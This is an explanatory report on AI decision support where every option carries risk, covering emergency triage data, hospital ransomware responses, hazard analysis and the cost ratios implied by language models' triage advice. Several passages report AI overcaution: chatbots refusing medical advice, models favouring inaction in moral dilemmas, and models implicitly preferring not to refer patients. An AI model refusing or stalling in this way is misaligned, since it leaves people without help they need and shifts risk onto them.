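# AI decision support when every available option carries serious risk

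## Decisions with no safe option and the part AI plays in them

AI decision support is software that helps a person or an organisation choose what to do. It may collect the facts of a case, estimate risks, suggest a course of action or carry one out. Hospitals, emergency planners, security teams, police forces and armed forces use it. In many of the choices they face, every available option may seriously hurt someone.

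Suppose a 69-year-old woman comes to a walk-in clinic short of breath and unusually tired. She has no chest pain, and her pulse and blood pressure are close to normal. She may have caught a virus, or she may be having a heart attack, which does not always cause pain in older people. The nurse can send her home or to the emergency department of the nearest hospital, which is full.

A patient sent home from an emergency department may die soon afterwards. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) examined about ten million emergency visits between 2007 and 2012 after which patients on Medicare (the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people) went home. The study excluded patients aged 90 or over and those with a known life-limiting illness, yet 12,375 of the visits, or 0.12%, were followed by death within a week. Breathlessness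 and fatigue were each about three times as common in those visits as in the others. The death rate after discharge was 0.27% at the hospitals that admitted the fewest patients and 0.08% at those that admitted the most, even though patients at the low-admission hospitals were healthier overall. The researchers point out that insurance claims cannot show whether admission would have saved any of these people. For some complaints, good tests now make the risk very small, but only at clinics that have them. *Clinical Outcomes, Healthcare Utilization, and Cost* found that only five of 8,045 patients who went home after a normal blood test for heart damage had a heart attack in the next 30 days.

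The hospital carries a different risk, part of which falls on strangers. In *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, Church (2026) reported for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the British emergency doctors' professional body, that more than 170,000 people spent over 12 hours in English emergency departments in October 2026. In *The State of Emergency Medicine in England*, RCEM estimates that 15,860 deaths in 2025 were linked to long waits. It explains the calculation in *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026). Earlier research had found one extra death for every 72 patients who waited eight to twelve hours before admission to a ward. In 2025, 1,141,944 patients waited 12 hours or more before admission, and RCEM divided that number by 72. The college calls the result conservative, presumably because these patients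 waited longer than those in the research.

The number of deaths caused by A&E crowding is uncertain. Ryan McHenry of the University of Glasgow and colleagues studied 134 departments, which were running at 175% of capacity on average. According to Hits Radio's *Overcrowding in A&E's ‘increases risk of death’*, McHenry estimated that crowding causes around 550 deaths a week in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with a plausible range of 33 to 1,083.

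The difference between one death in 72 and 0.12% doesn't show that home is safer, because doctors had judged the American patients well enough to leave and the English patients ill enough to stay. RCEM blames the long waits mainly on "exit block", in which patients who need a ward bed cannot leave the emergency department because none is free. The woman adds little to that problem if the hospital examines her and sends her home within a few hours, but she takes up a bed if it admits her as a precaution. The harm of an unnecessary referral therefore depends on what the hospital does next, and a system that assigns the same harm to every referral will misestimate it.

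The nurse is doing triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need help or by who should get it first. Escalation means passing a case to a higher level of response, which is the emergency department here and may be the police or a crisis team elsewhere. Between states, escalation means a move to more severe threats or force. Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and if the case was an emergency, the nurse has missed it. Over-triage is rating a case as more urgent than it is, and a wrong escalation is a false alarm. Allocation is deciding who gets help when there is not enough for everyone.

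### Why there may be no safe option

A decision may have no safe option because of uncertainty, scarcity or interaction. The cause matters because better prediction helps with some of these more than others.

Under uncertainty, nobody knows which option will do the harm. In the case of the woman at the clinic, a perfect test for every dangerous cause of breathlessness would remove most of the nurse's difficulty.

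When help is scarce, people can help one person only by taking help from another. When an emergency department has no room left, ambulance crews wait outside with their patients and cannot answer the next call. A dispatcher may know exactly how ill the patient in the ambulance and the next caller are, but still have only one crew for both of them.

In some decisions with no safe option, the harm depends on how others respond. A government that fears an attack can put its forces on alert, but the rival may read the alert as preparation for a first strike. If the government does nothing, it may be unprepared for an attack. Data on past crises are of limited use here because the rival is watching and the decision itself changes the probability of war.

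In an Ipsos poll for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, 42% of patients said they would hesitate to go to an emergency department because of the waits. A cautious rule that sends more people to hospital could therefore lengthen the waits and deter some of the people who most need to go.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses a narrower concept, the difficult decision. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek defined difficult decisions as those "where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists", and where uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values complicate the choice. Of these features, disagreement is the one an outsider can observe. It also means that an AI system cannot be tested in the usual way, by comparing its output with agreed answers. DARPA's programme instead set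 out to measure how closely an algorithm resembles decision-makers whom others trust.

By this definition, only part of the nurse's problem is difficult. Whether the woman was having a heart attack usually becomes clear within days. But two experienced nurses who agree that the chance of a heart attack is one in a hundred may still disagree about whether it justifies taking the last free cubicle. The assessor, the person or body who judges whether a system may be used, can use later events to check the system's estimates, but not to settle whether it struck the right balance.

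### Refusing, waiting and handing over

An adviser, human or software, can also decline to answer, wait for more information or pass the case to someone else. Each of these options has harms of its own, so none avoids the problem, though a developer worried about liability may well prefer them.

Suppose the woman had typed her symptoms into a chatbot, and it had replied that it could not give medical advice. She would still have had to choose between going to hospital and staying at home, but without help. Both options carry risk. In *Patient characteristics, triage utilisation, level of care, and outcomes*, the researchers judged that a trip to hospital could have prevented the deaths of five patients, 0.38% of those whom ambulance crews had not transported. They weighed this against the finding that people over 65 run a greater risk of harm if they stay long in an emergency department.

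Waiting is sometimes the best choice because it allows time to gather more information. Doctors often watch patients with chest pain for some hours and repeat the tests. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* reports that among 12,853 visits that ended in discharge after a short observation, 25 patients (0.20%) had an acute coronary event or a cardiac arrest in the following 30 days. But observation takes up space and staff attention, and a patient who is having a heart attack loses heart muscle in the meantime.

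The usual safeguard is to hand the case to a person, which engineers call deferral, and its value depends on how good that person is. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments where nurses rated patients on a standard five-level scale. The nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits, over-triaged 28.9%, and identified 66% of the critically ill patients. The researchers judged each rating against the treatment the patient went on to receive, which nobody could know on arrival, so the figures overstate the errors a better nurse could have avoided. They still show that a case is not necessarily safe once a person has it. That person may also have no time. In a March 2026 survey by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, around 60% of the doctors who lead English emergency departments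 said theirs was moderately understaffed, and just over a fifth said it was severely understaffed.

Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, may favour inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. A second study, with 490 people, gave the same result. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the advice even when the act in question stayed the same. Both studies used moral puzzles rather than clinical decisions, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the test is easy to repeat on a current system. An assessor can ask it "Should I go to hospital?" and "Should I stay at home?"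 about the same symptoms, and count how often the two answers conflict.

### What the software does

AI can play four roles in the nurse's decision. It can inform her by gathering and summarising information about the patient, rank the patient against others by risk, recommend what to do, or act without waiting for her. These roles are based on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided the functions that machines can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In triage, the analysis usually takes the form of ranking.

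Hospitals already routinely use AI to inform clinicians. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic record system, have adopted software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. In August 2026, Harden reported in *AI in Emergency Medicine* that US emergency departments also use AI to analyse scans and monitor vital signs, generally in support of clinicians. Even this supporting role carries risk, because a summary that leaves out the woman's tiredness will affect every later step.

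Ranking is also common, at least on hospital wards. In a 2024 survey described in Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025), 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records, and 92% of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare. The evidence on triage before admission is thinner. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage in October and concluded that AI triage models needed more testing before routine use. Their review also covers the most familiar recommending systems, the symptom checkers that tell people whether to seek care. These generally catch more emergencies but raise more false alarms as a result.

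Systems that act alone are common in computer security but rarer in emergency medicine. A security program that detects an intruder may disconnect the infected machine from the network before anyone has looked, and in a hospital that machine may be running a scanner. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), the agency's Turek expected his programme's work to lead to both fully and semi-automated decisions, with people able to override the algorithm.

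The roles are less separate in practice than in theory. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. If staff always see patients in the order that software ranks them, the software determines who waits, however its maker describes it.

Three kinds of system fill most of these roles. A risk score is a number, often a probability, that indicates how likely something bad is to happen to a patient. An alarm goes off when a score or measurement crosses a threshold, so whoever set the threshold has already decided how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. A language model produces text and can serve in any of the roles. Its makers may never have set a threshold, in which case an assessor has to work out from its answers to many cases when it tends to escalate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative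 AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI, which includes language models, in their electronic records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a risk score sorts 100 patients at the clinic into four bands, and 10 of the patients turn out to have an emergency. The numbers are invented.

| Risk band | Patients | Emergencies | No emergency | Share with an emergency |
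|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15 | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| High | 11 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Lowest | 55 | 1 | 54 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the clinic sends the top two bands to hospital, it catches 8 of the 10 emergencies, a sensitivity of 80%. It also sends 18 of the 90 patients who had no emergency, a false-alarm rate of 20%. (Medical papers often give the specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) The nurse can't tell from these two rates alone how likely a flagged patient is to have an emergency, because that also depends on how common emergencies are. Here, 8 of the 26 flagged patients have one, or 31%. If only one in every 100 patients had an emergency, about 4% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

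The clinic can draw the line elsewhere. If it sends only the highest band, sensitivity falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. If it sends the top three bands, sensitivity rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every place the line could go. Each point on the curve is called an operating point, and the choice among them depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

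The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole graph in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an emergency has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 1 for a score that ranks perfectly and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The table contains 900 pairs of one patient with an emergency and one without, and the score orders the equivalent of 756 of them correctly, so the AUC here is 0.84.

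The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a system ranks urgent cases above less urgent ones. Calibration is how closely the system's stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a system doubled the calibrated risks for four bands of patients, from 40%, 18%, 5% and 2% to 80%, 36%, 10% and 4%, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same. But a clinic that escalates everyone above 8% would then escalate the third band as well, catching one more emergency and raising 18 more false alarms.

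Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and obtained an AUC of 0.874. They warned that the AUC does not show that a system makes better decisions at the decision threshold a hospital would use. They also found that studies often reported calibration poorly and that few had tested their models in new hospitals. They project, from assumptions rather than observed patients, that AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If the low ends of those ranges go together, as do the high ends, that is three to four extra false alarms for each additional critical illness caught. A half-empty department could easily absorb them, but one running at 175% of its capacity would have to make other patients wait.

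## Listing the options, the harms and the people who bear them

An assessor needs to know the options before judging whether a system recommends the right one. A simple way to list them is in a table with a row for everything the organisation could do, including waiting and following only part of the recommendation. Each row gives the option's harms, how likely they are, how soon they would occur, whether they are reversible and who would suffer them. The assessor weighs the harms against each other later.

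Suppose security software at a 400-bed hospital flags a hacking tool on two servers at two in the morning. The alert may be false, but criminals often use this tool before they release ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that they can demand payment to unlock them. An AI system recommends disconnecting the whole network at once. The security analyst on duty can do that, disconnect only the two servers, take half an hour to investigate, or leave everything running and monitor the network.

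| Option | Main harms | How likely | How soon | Can anyone undo them? | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect everything | Staff lose records, scans and test results | Near certain, even if the alert is false | Minutes | The outage, yes; a missed treatment, often not | Inpatients, ward staff, patients in diverted ambulances, nearby hospitals |
| Disconnect the two servers | Their services stop; the intruder may already be elsewhere | First harm near certain; second depends on how far the intruder has got | Minutes; hours to weeks | The outage, yes; encryption, only with good backups or a key | Departments that use the servers; everyone if the attack spreads |
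| Investigate for 30 minutes while wards print drug charts | The intruder may use the time | Low if the intruder is still exploring, high if encryption has begun | Minutes | As above | Everyone if the attack spreads |
| Keep watching | Encryption and theft of data | None if the alert is false, high if it is real | Hours to weeks | Encryption, sometimes; theft, no | All patients, and anyone whose data the hospital holds |

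Disconnecting everything does harm even if the alert is false. Watching does harm only if the attack is real, so an analyst who has seen many false alerts has good reason to watch.

### All three responses in one attack

When ransomware hit Ireland's public health service, the HSE, in 2021, different organisations responded by watching, taking partial action or disconnecting everything. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) reconstructs the events. An employee opened an infected spreadsheet on 18 March. On 31 March, antivirus software on the same computer detected two tools commonly used by ransomware groups, but did not block them because it was in monitor mode. The intruder began taking over HSE servers on 7 May. On 13 May, a supplier warned the HSE of unhandled alerts on at least 16 systems, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran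 at 1 a.m. on 14 May.

Other organisations had acted sooner. On 12 May a hospital that PwC calls Hospital A reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health installed detection software on most of its systems, which blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. Hospital C had asked its own supplier about similar alerts on 10 May. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, so the hospital didn't investigate, and the ransomware ran there too.

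The HSE chose full isolation just after 5 a.m. on 14 May, after the attacker had begun encrypting its systems. It cut all connections and switched the systems off, which shut the attacker out. Clinicians lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Recovery took over four months, even though the attacker released a decryption key within a week.

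These events support early partial action, but PwC reviewed an attack that turned out to be real, so it could not include hospitals that reset thousands of passwords over a false alarm. Partial action also depends on knowing where the intruder is. On 13 May the HSE concluded that the suspicious activity came from Hospital A, but it came from the HSE's own servers.

Hospital A kept the ransomware out, yet it was one of the five centres where radiotherapy stopped. Hospitals of its type have their own computers but also use the national infrastructure, so the national shutdown probably affected it. The last column of the table should therefore include other organisations that depend on the network.

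### How much harm an outage does to patients

The best estimate of deaths comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used Medicare claims to compare patients who were in hospital when a ransomware attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. It then made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. The attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, against an average of 3.74%. When the comparison hospitals were instead ones attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points.

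The lower figure is one extra death for every 79 patients. If 200 of the people in the 400-bed hospital resembled those in the study, an attack would kill two or three of them.

An earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay put the main increase at 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. According to *Ransomware*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, other researchers questioned whether the early findings were significant. The revised, published figure meets a stricter standard, although the evidence weakens when the two largest attacks are left out. The manuscript also found no rise in 30-day mortality, so part of the increase may reflect a change in when or where people died.

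A bigger limitation for the analyst is that the study measures the combined effect of the attack and the hospital's response. Hospitals under attack often shut down systems themselves, so the extra deaths may come from the encryption, the shutdown or both. McGlave and colleagues found a larger increase, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. This suggests that losing the systems causes much of the harm, whether the attacker or the hospital disables them. The figures are a reasonable warning about outages that last days, but they can't reliably be used to estimate the harm of disconnecting a network for an hour because of a false alarm.

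Security measures can also do harm long after an incident. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes research that found higher death rates among heart attack patients in the months and years after a data breach. The researchers blamed hospitals' security changes rather than the hackers. But McGlave and colleagues point out that research on breaches also covers events such as misplaced laptops, so this finding has little bearing on emergency isolation. It is more relevant if the hospital keeps the new restrictions afterwards.

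### Who bears the harm

When a nurse is considering one patient, it is easy to identify the person the decision is about. The network decision affects everyone whose care depends on the hospital's computers, and some of them have far more to lose than others. A patient waiting for an urgent blood result may be in danger within the hour, while someone recovering from a minor operation may hardly notice. McGlave and colleagues estimated that the death rate rose by about 2.2 percentage points among Black patients already in hospital, well above the increase for patients as a whole, a difference that a single average would hide.

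Some people lose when an organisation helps someone else. Physician's Weekly's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024) reports a study of Californian hospitals by Abouk and Powell (2024). Emergency visits fell by 16% at attacked hospitals in the second week and rose by 7% at nearby hospitals in the third. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. This is somewhat reassuring about diverting ambulances, but it does not cover the patients who spent longer on the road.

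The effects can spread beyond the people first affected. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reported that hospitals needed more type O blood because of the attack and a fall in donations. Hospitals use type O blood when they cannot quickly match a patient's own type, so the shortage could affect people far from London.

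Front-line staff have to keep care going without the usual information. During the Irish attack, managers identified a risk of burnout within days. The state took a week to confirm that its insurance scheme covered doctors, nurses and midwives treating patients without their normal systems. Until then, these clinicians could reasonably have worried about being held responsible for errors caused by the shutdown.

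The deploying organisation pays for the recovery and may lose income. The developer, a security company, may lose its reputation if it misses an attack, but if it disconnects a hospital unnecessarily, it can say that it was being careful. The developer therefore has a reason to recommend disconnection too often, unless the contract holds it responsible for both errors. The public pays for a state-run hospital, relies on it in an emergency and may have private medical information in its files.

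### Whose harm goes unrecorded

Organisations usually record their own losses better than they record harm to patients. After the Synnovis cyber attack, HSJ, a British magazine for health managers, reported costs of about £33 million for Synnovis and £35.7 million for the NHS, with some possible overlap. The patient harm took much longer to establish. In November 2024, Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024) reported 119 harmful incidents, none of them severe, with 91 still under review. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported two severe cases by January 2025.

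Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025) reports that the total had reached 170 a year after the attack. That count listed only one severe case and no deaths. King's College Hospital then confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death. Claims Journal (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials had publicly linked a death to a cyberattack. An assessor who relied on the first count would have entered no deaths and no severe harm in the table.

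Records are worst during an outage because staff are working on paper. Irish clinics gave some patients temporary record numbers, and staff were still matching these to the permanent files months later. There is even less record of what happens to people who never arrive. In south-east London, the two main hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. If one of those patients were diagnosed with cancer late, it might be that nobody would connect the late diagnosis with the attack.

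Proving that an attack caused a particular death is harder still. After a 2020 attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, an ambulance took a dying woman to another emergency department more than an hour away, but prosecutors concluded that they could not prove the attack caused her death. The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds* reports that the head of the HSE said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the Irish attack. Officials may say this sincerely and still have missed deaths. At the rates Neprash and colleagues found, 1,000 inpatients would suffer about 13 deaths on top of the 37 expected without an attack, and a doctor reading the 50 files might not be able to tell which deaths were the extra ones.

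For this reason the assessor should mark harms that nobody has measured as unknown. An empty cell looks too much like a zero.

### What the AI system takes into account

Researchers are building language-model agents to plan and carry out the response to cyberattacks, and most are designed to restore the network. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), the model proposes several actions and a planning program chooses among them by expected recovery time, which helps filter out invented or useless steps. But if recovery time is the only measure, an hour without the payroll system counts the same as an hour without blood results.

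Other systems predict what an action will do before taking it. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) forecasts the results of several actions, takes the one that looks best and revises its theory of the attack if new alerts don't match the forecast. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) tests plans on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected system. Testing on a copy of the servers can show that a command would fail, but it won't show that a ward has no paper drug charts unless someone has added the wards to the model.

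The same gap could appear in DARPA's programme on difficult decisions, which has moved from battlefield triage to cybersecurity. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, a software company in the programme, explains that the new phase weighs whether data stays secret, correct and accessible (confidentiality, integrity and availability). DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the medical phase. A hospital would need to consider availability separately for each system, because patients can wait longer for some systems than for others.

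The assessor can ask the developer for a list that links each server to the clinical services it supports. Without one, the system cannot compare the harm of disconnecting different parts of the network. The HSE had no ready list of priority clinical systems in 2021, and PwC found that the HSE's response teams could not at first concentrate on the most urgent work.

### Hazard analysis without a safe state

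Engineers have formal methods for finding how a system might cause harm. In failure mode analysis, they list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. For the hospital, this would identify a faulty detector or a backup that doesn't work. The method may miss accidents in which every part works as designed. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its sensors produced false signals as the landing legs extended. The software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

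The hospital could have the same kind of accident. The detector correctly finds a hacking tool, the AI system correctly follows its rule, and the network disconnects as designed, but a patient dies because a doctor cannot see a test result. To catch this, the analysis needs to include a row for isolation that works perfectly and list "network off" as a condition with its own effects, even if the engineers think of it as the fallback.

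System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled rather than how it fails. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally for the reasons those actions might occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a controller can be a person, a team, a program or a language-model agent. In the hospital, the diagram would probably show that the AI system receives alerts from computers but nothing from the wards.

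Analysts run into difficulty when they turn hazards into rules. *E-LENS* (2025) describes STPA as dividing conditions into losses, hazards and safe states. The hospital has at least two hazards: intruders can reach clinical systems, or staff can't reach them. Analysts following the handbook usually reverse each hazard to get a rule, so the rules would be that intruders must never be able to reach the systems and staff must always be able to. During a suspected attack, the hospital may be unable to follow both.

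The worst case is a death whether or not the hospital isolates, so the analysts can't choose by worst case alone. The handbook deliberately leaves out how likely the worst case is, which is sensible when engineers can design the system to prevent an unsafe action. Here, the analysts have to use the likelihoods and timings from the table of options. They can also use a second kind of rule in the handbook, which sets out what must happen to limit losses once a hazard has occurred. For example, if the hospital disconnects its laboratory, someone must carry urgent results to the wards by hand.

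Designers of emergency systems often neglect this kind of planning. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies and found inadequate fail-safe and fail-operational design. A fail-safe system switches to a harmless state when something breaks, while a fail-operational one keeps working. A hospital needs fail-operational information systems because turning them off is never harmless.

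### The four kinds of unsafe control action

In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The handbook illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes, which might fail to brake on landing, brake during take-off, brake too late or release too soon. The control action to examine in the hospital is the command to disconnect.

**Not giving the command** can be unsafe, as when the system fails to recommend isolation while an intruder holds administrators' passwords. The Irish antivirus software failed in a similar way when it detected the hacking tools but let them run. Because STPA treats inaction as potentially unsafe, it suits these decisions better than a method that takes doing nothing as its starting point.

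**Giving the command** can cause harm if the system disconnects the whole hospital over a false alert, or when the intruder has reached only two office computers. It can also cause harm if the action is too weak or aimed at the wrong place. If the HSE had acted on its mistaken belief about Hospital A, it might have cut off the hospital and left its own infected servers running.

Taking an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order can cause harm. The HSE decided to cut its connections four hours after the ransomware ran. Disconnecting too early can also hurt people, if the wards have not yet printed drug charts and allergy lists. A hospital that cuts off its networked phones before calling the wards will have to send runners.

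**Stopping too soon or continuing too long.** If the hospital reconnects infected machines, the intruder may return. The HSE therefore let each system rejoin the network only after it met set requirements. But if investigators have ruled out an attack, every extra hour of isolation harms patients for no benefit. Where disconnecting and reconnecting are separate commands, the handbook treats this as a question of when to give the command to reconnect.

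In the brake example, sensors can usually distinguish a landing from a take-off, but the analyst at two in the morning cannot be sure whether the attack is real and so cannot follow a rule like "disconnect only in a real attack". The rules need to refer to things the analyst can observe. The hospital might allow the system to disconnect everything immediately if files are being encrypted, but otherwise require it to list the services that would stop, then wait for a person's approval. It might also require a senior clinician and a security manager to review any disconnection every hour.

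Such rules often rely on paper records as a safeguard. According to the handbook, analysts should include an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may also fail. The HSE had never planned for a complete loss of its computers. An assessor should ask to see a ward switch to paper on a night shift before accepting that staff can do it.

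## Setting how many false alarms to accept for each missed emergency

In triage, deciding how much each harm should count is largely a matter of setting the cost ratio, which is how many times worse the people in charge consider a missed emergency to be than a false alarm. This ratio fixes the threshold, the estimated probability of an emergency above which a system recommends escalation. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first formal use of this idea in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who published their analyses in 1975 and 1980.

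### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the woman at the clinic has an emergency. C_FN is the cost of missing it (a false negative) and C_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). "Cost" here covers harm of every kind, not only money. Sending her to hospital is a mistake only if she has no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she has one, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Hospital is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

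p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability of an emergency at which the system should raise an alarm depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a tenth as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The nurse who would give the last free cubicle to a patient with a one in a hundred chance of a heart attack is treating a miss as at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The nurse who disagreed is using a lower ratio.

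Developers sometimes choose a threshold without weighing the harm of a missed emergency against the harm of a false alarm. One common method is to pick the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this implicitly sets the threshold at the share of patients who have the condition. If 5% of patients have an emergency, the implied ratio is 19:1, and if 1% do, it is 99:1. The ratio would rise as emergencies became rarer, even though missing one would be no worse than before.

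### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people consult a triage system and 50 of them have an emergency. The developer offers two operating points. Point A catches 48% of emergencies and raises false alarms for 10% of the other patients. Point B catches 95% and raises false alarms for 20%. The table gives averages, so it includes half patients, and it counts each false alarm as one unit of harm.

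| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 24 | 47.5 |
| Emergencies missed | 26 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 190 |
| Total cost if a miss counts the same as a false alarm | 121 | 192.5 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 4 times as much | 199 | 200 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 10 times as much | 355 | 215 |

Moving from A to B avoids 23.5 misses and adds 95 false alarms, or about four false alarms for each miss avoided. B is therefore better if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

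That figure depends on how common emergencies are. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had one, moving to B would avoid 4.7 misses and add 99 false alarms, so a miss would have to count about 21 times as much as a false alarm to justify the move. A hospital that uses a system on a telephone advice line may need a different operating point from the emergency department where the system was tested, even if it weighs the harms the same way.

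### The cost ratios implied by language models' advice

People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital rarely say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, but the chatbot's answers imply a ratio. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio for six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning (how much it works through a problem before answering), for 18 configurations in all. They reused written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service. In that test, the service caught 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the same rates as point A.

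The researchers put each case to a model in separate conversations. One patient was a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once and felt fine. In one conversation, they asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning consequences or decisions. In another, they required a yes or no answer to whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Across 1,248 cases, they fitted a statistical curve to find the probability at which each model's answers switched from mostly no to mostly yes. A model that switches at 20% is acting as though a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

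The models ranked patients well, with areas under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99 in the main accuracy analysis. That analysis used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, and left out 384 in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department immediately. When the researchers used all 1,248 cases and counted the uncertain ones as emergencies, the models with high reasoning scored between 0.88 and 0.94. When given no stated priority, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues concluded that an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, rather than an inability to recognise who was ill, could explain much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage.

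The 64 emergencies used to measure accuracy appear to be only four clinical stories, each written in 16 versions that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. A model could rank all four correctly and still miss other kinds of emergency that a clinic sees in a month.

All the default ratios favoured safety, some moderately and some strongly, and they changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that lowered that level to save money could therefore change its triage policy without anyone deciding to.

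The researchers also told the models which ratio to use, from 1:100 to 100:1. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed these instructions closely over most of the range when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds. The Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction at every level of reasoning but generally not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results.

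These instructions gave the costs as numbers and told the model that it had training in decision analysis. A developer or hospital could write such instructions, but a worried patient probably wouldn't.

Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, which affects what the recovered ratios mean. Suppose a model refers everyone it rates above 10%, which implies a ratio of 9:1. If 40% of the patients it rates at 10% really have an emergency, the hospital is effectively using a threshold of 40%, or a ratio of 1.5:1. The model would miss many emergencies while appearing cautious by its own estimates.

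Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a sample of local cases and that the hospital then choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total of false alarms and missed emergencies on that sample. This can correct for a model that consistently overstates or understates risk. It works only while the model still ranks patients well and its scores keep the same relationship to outcomes, so the hospital would have to repeat it periodically.

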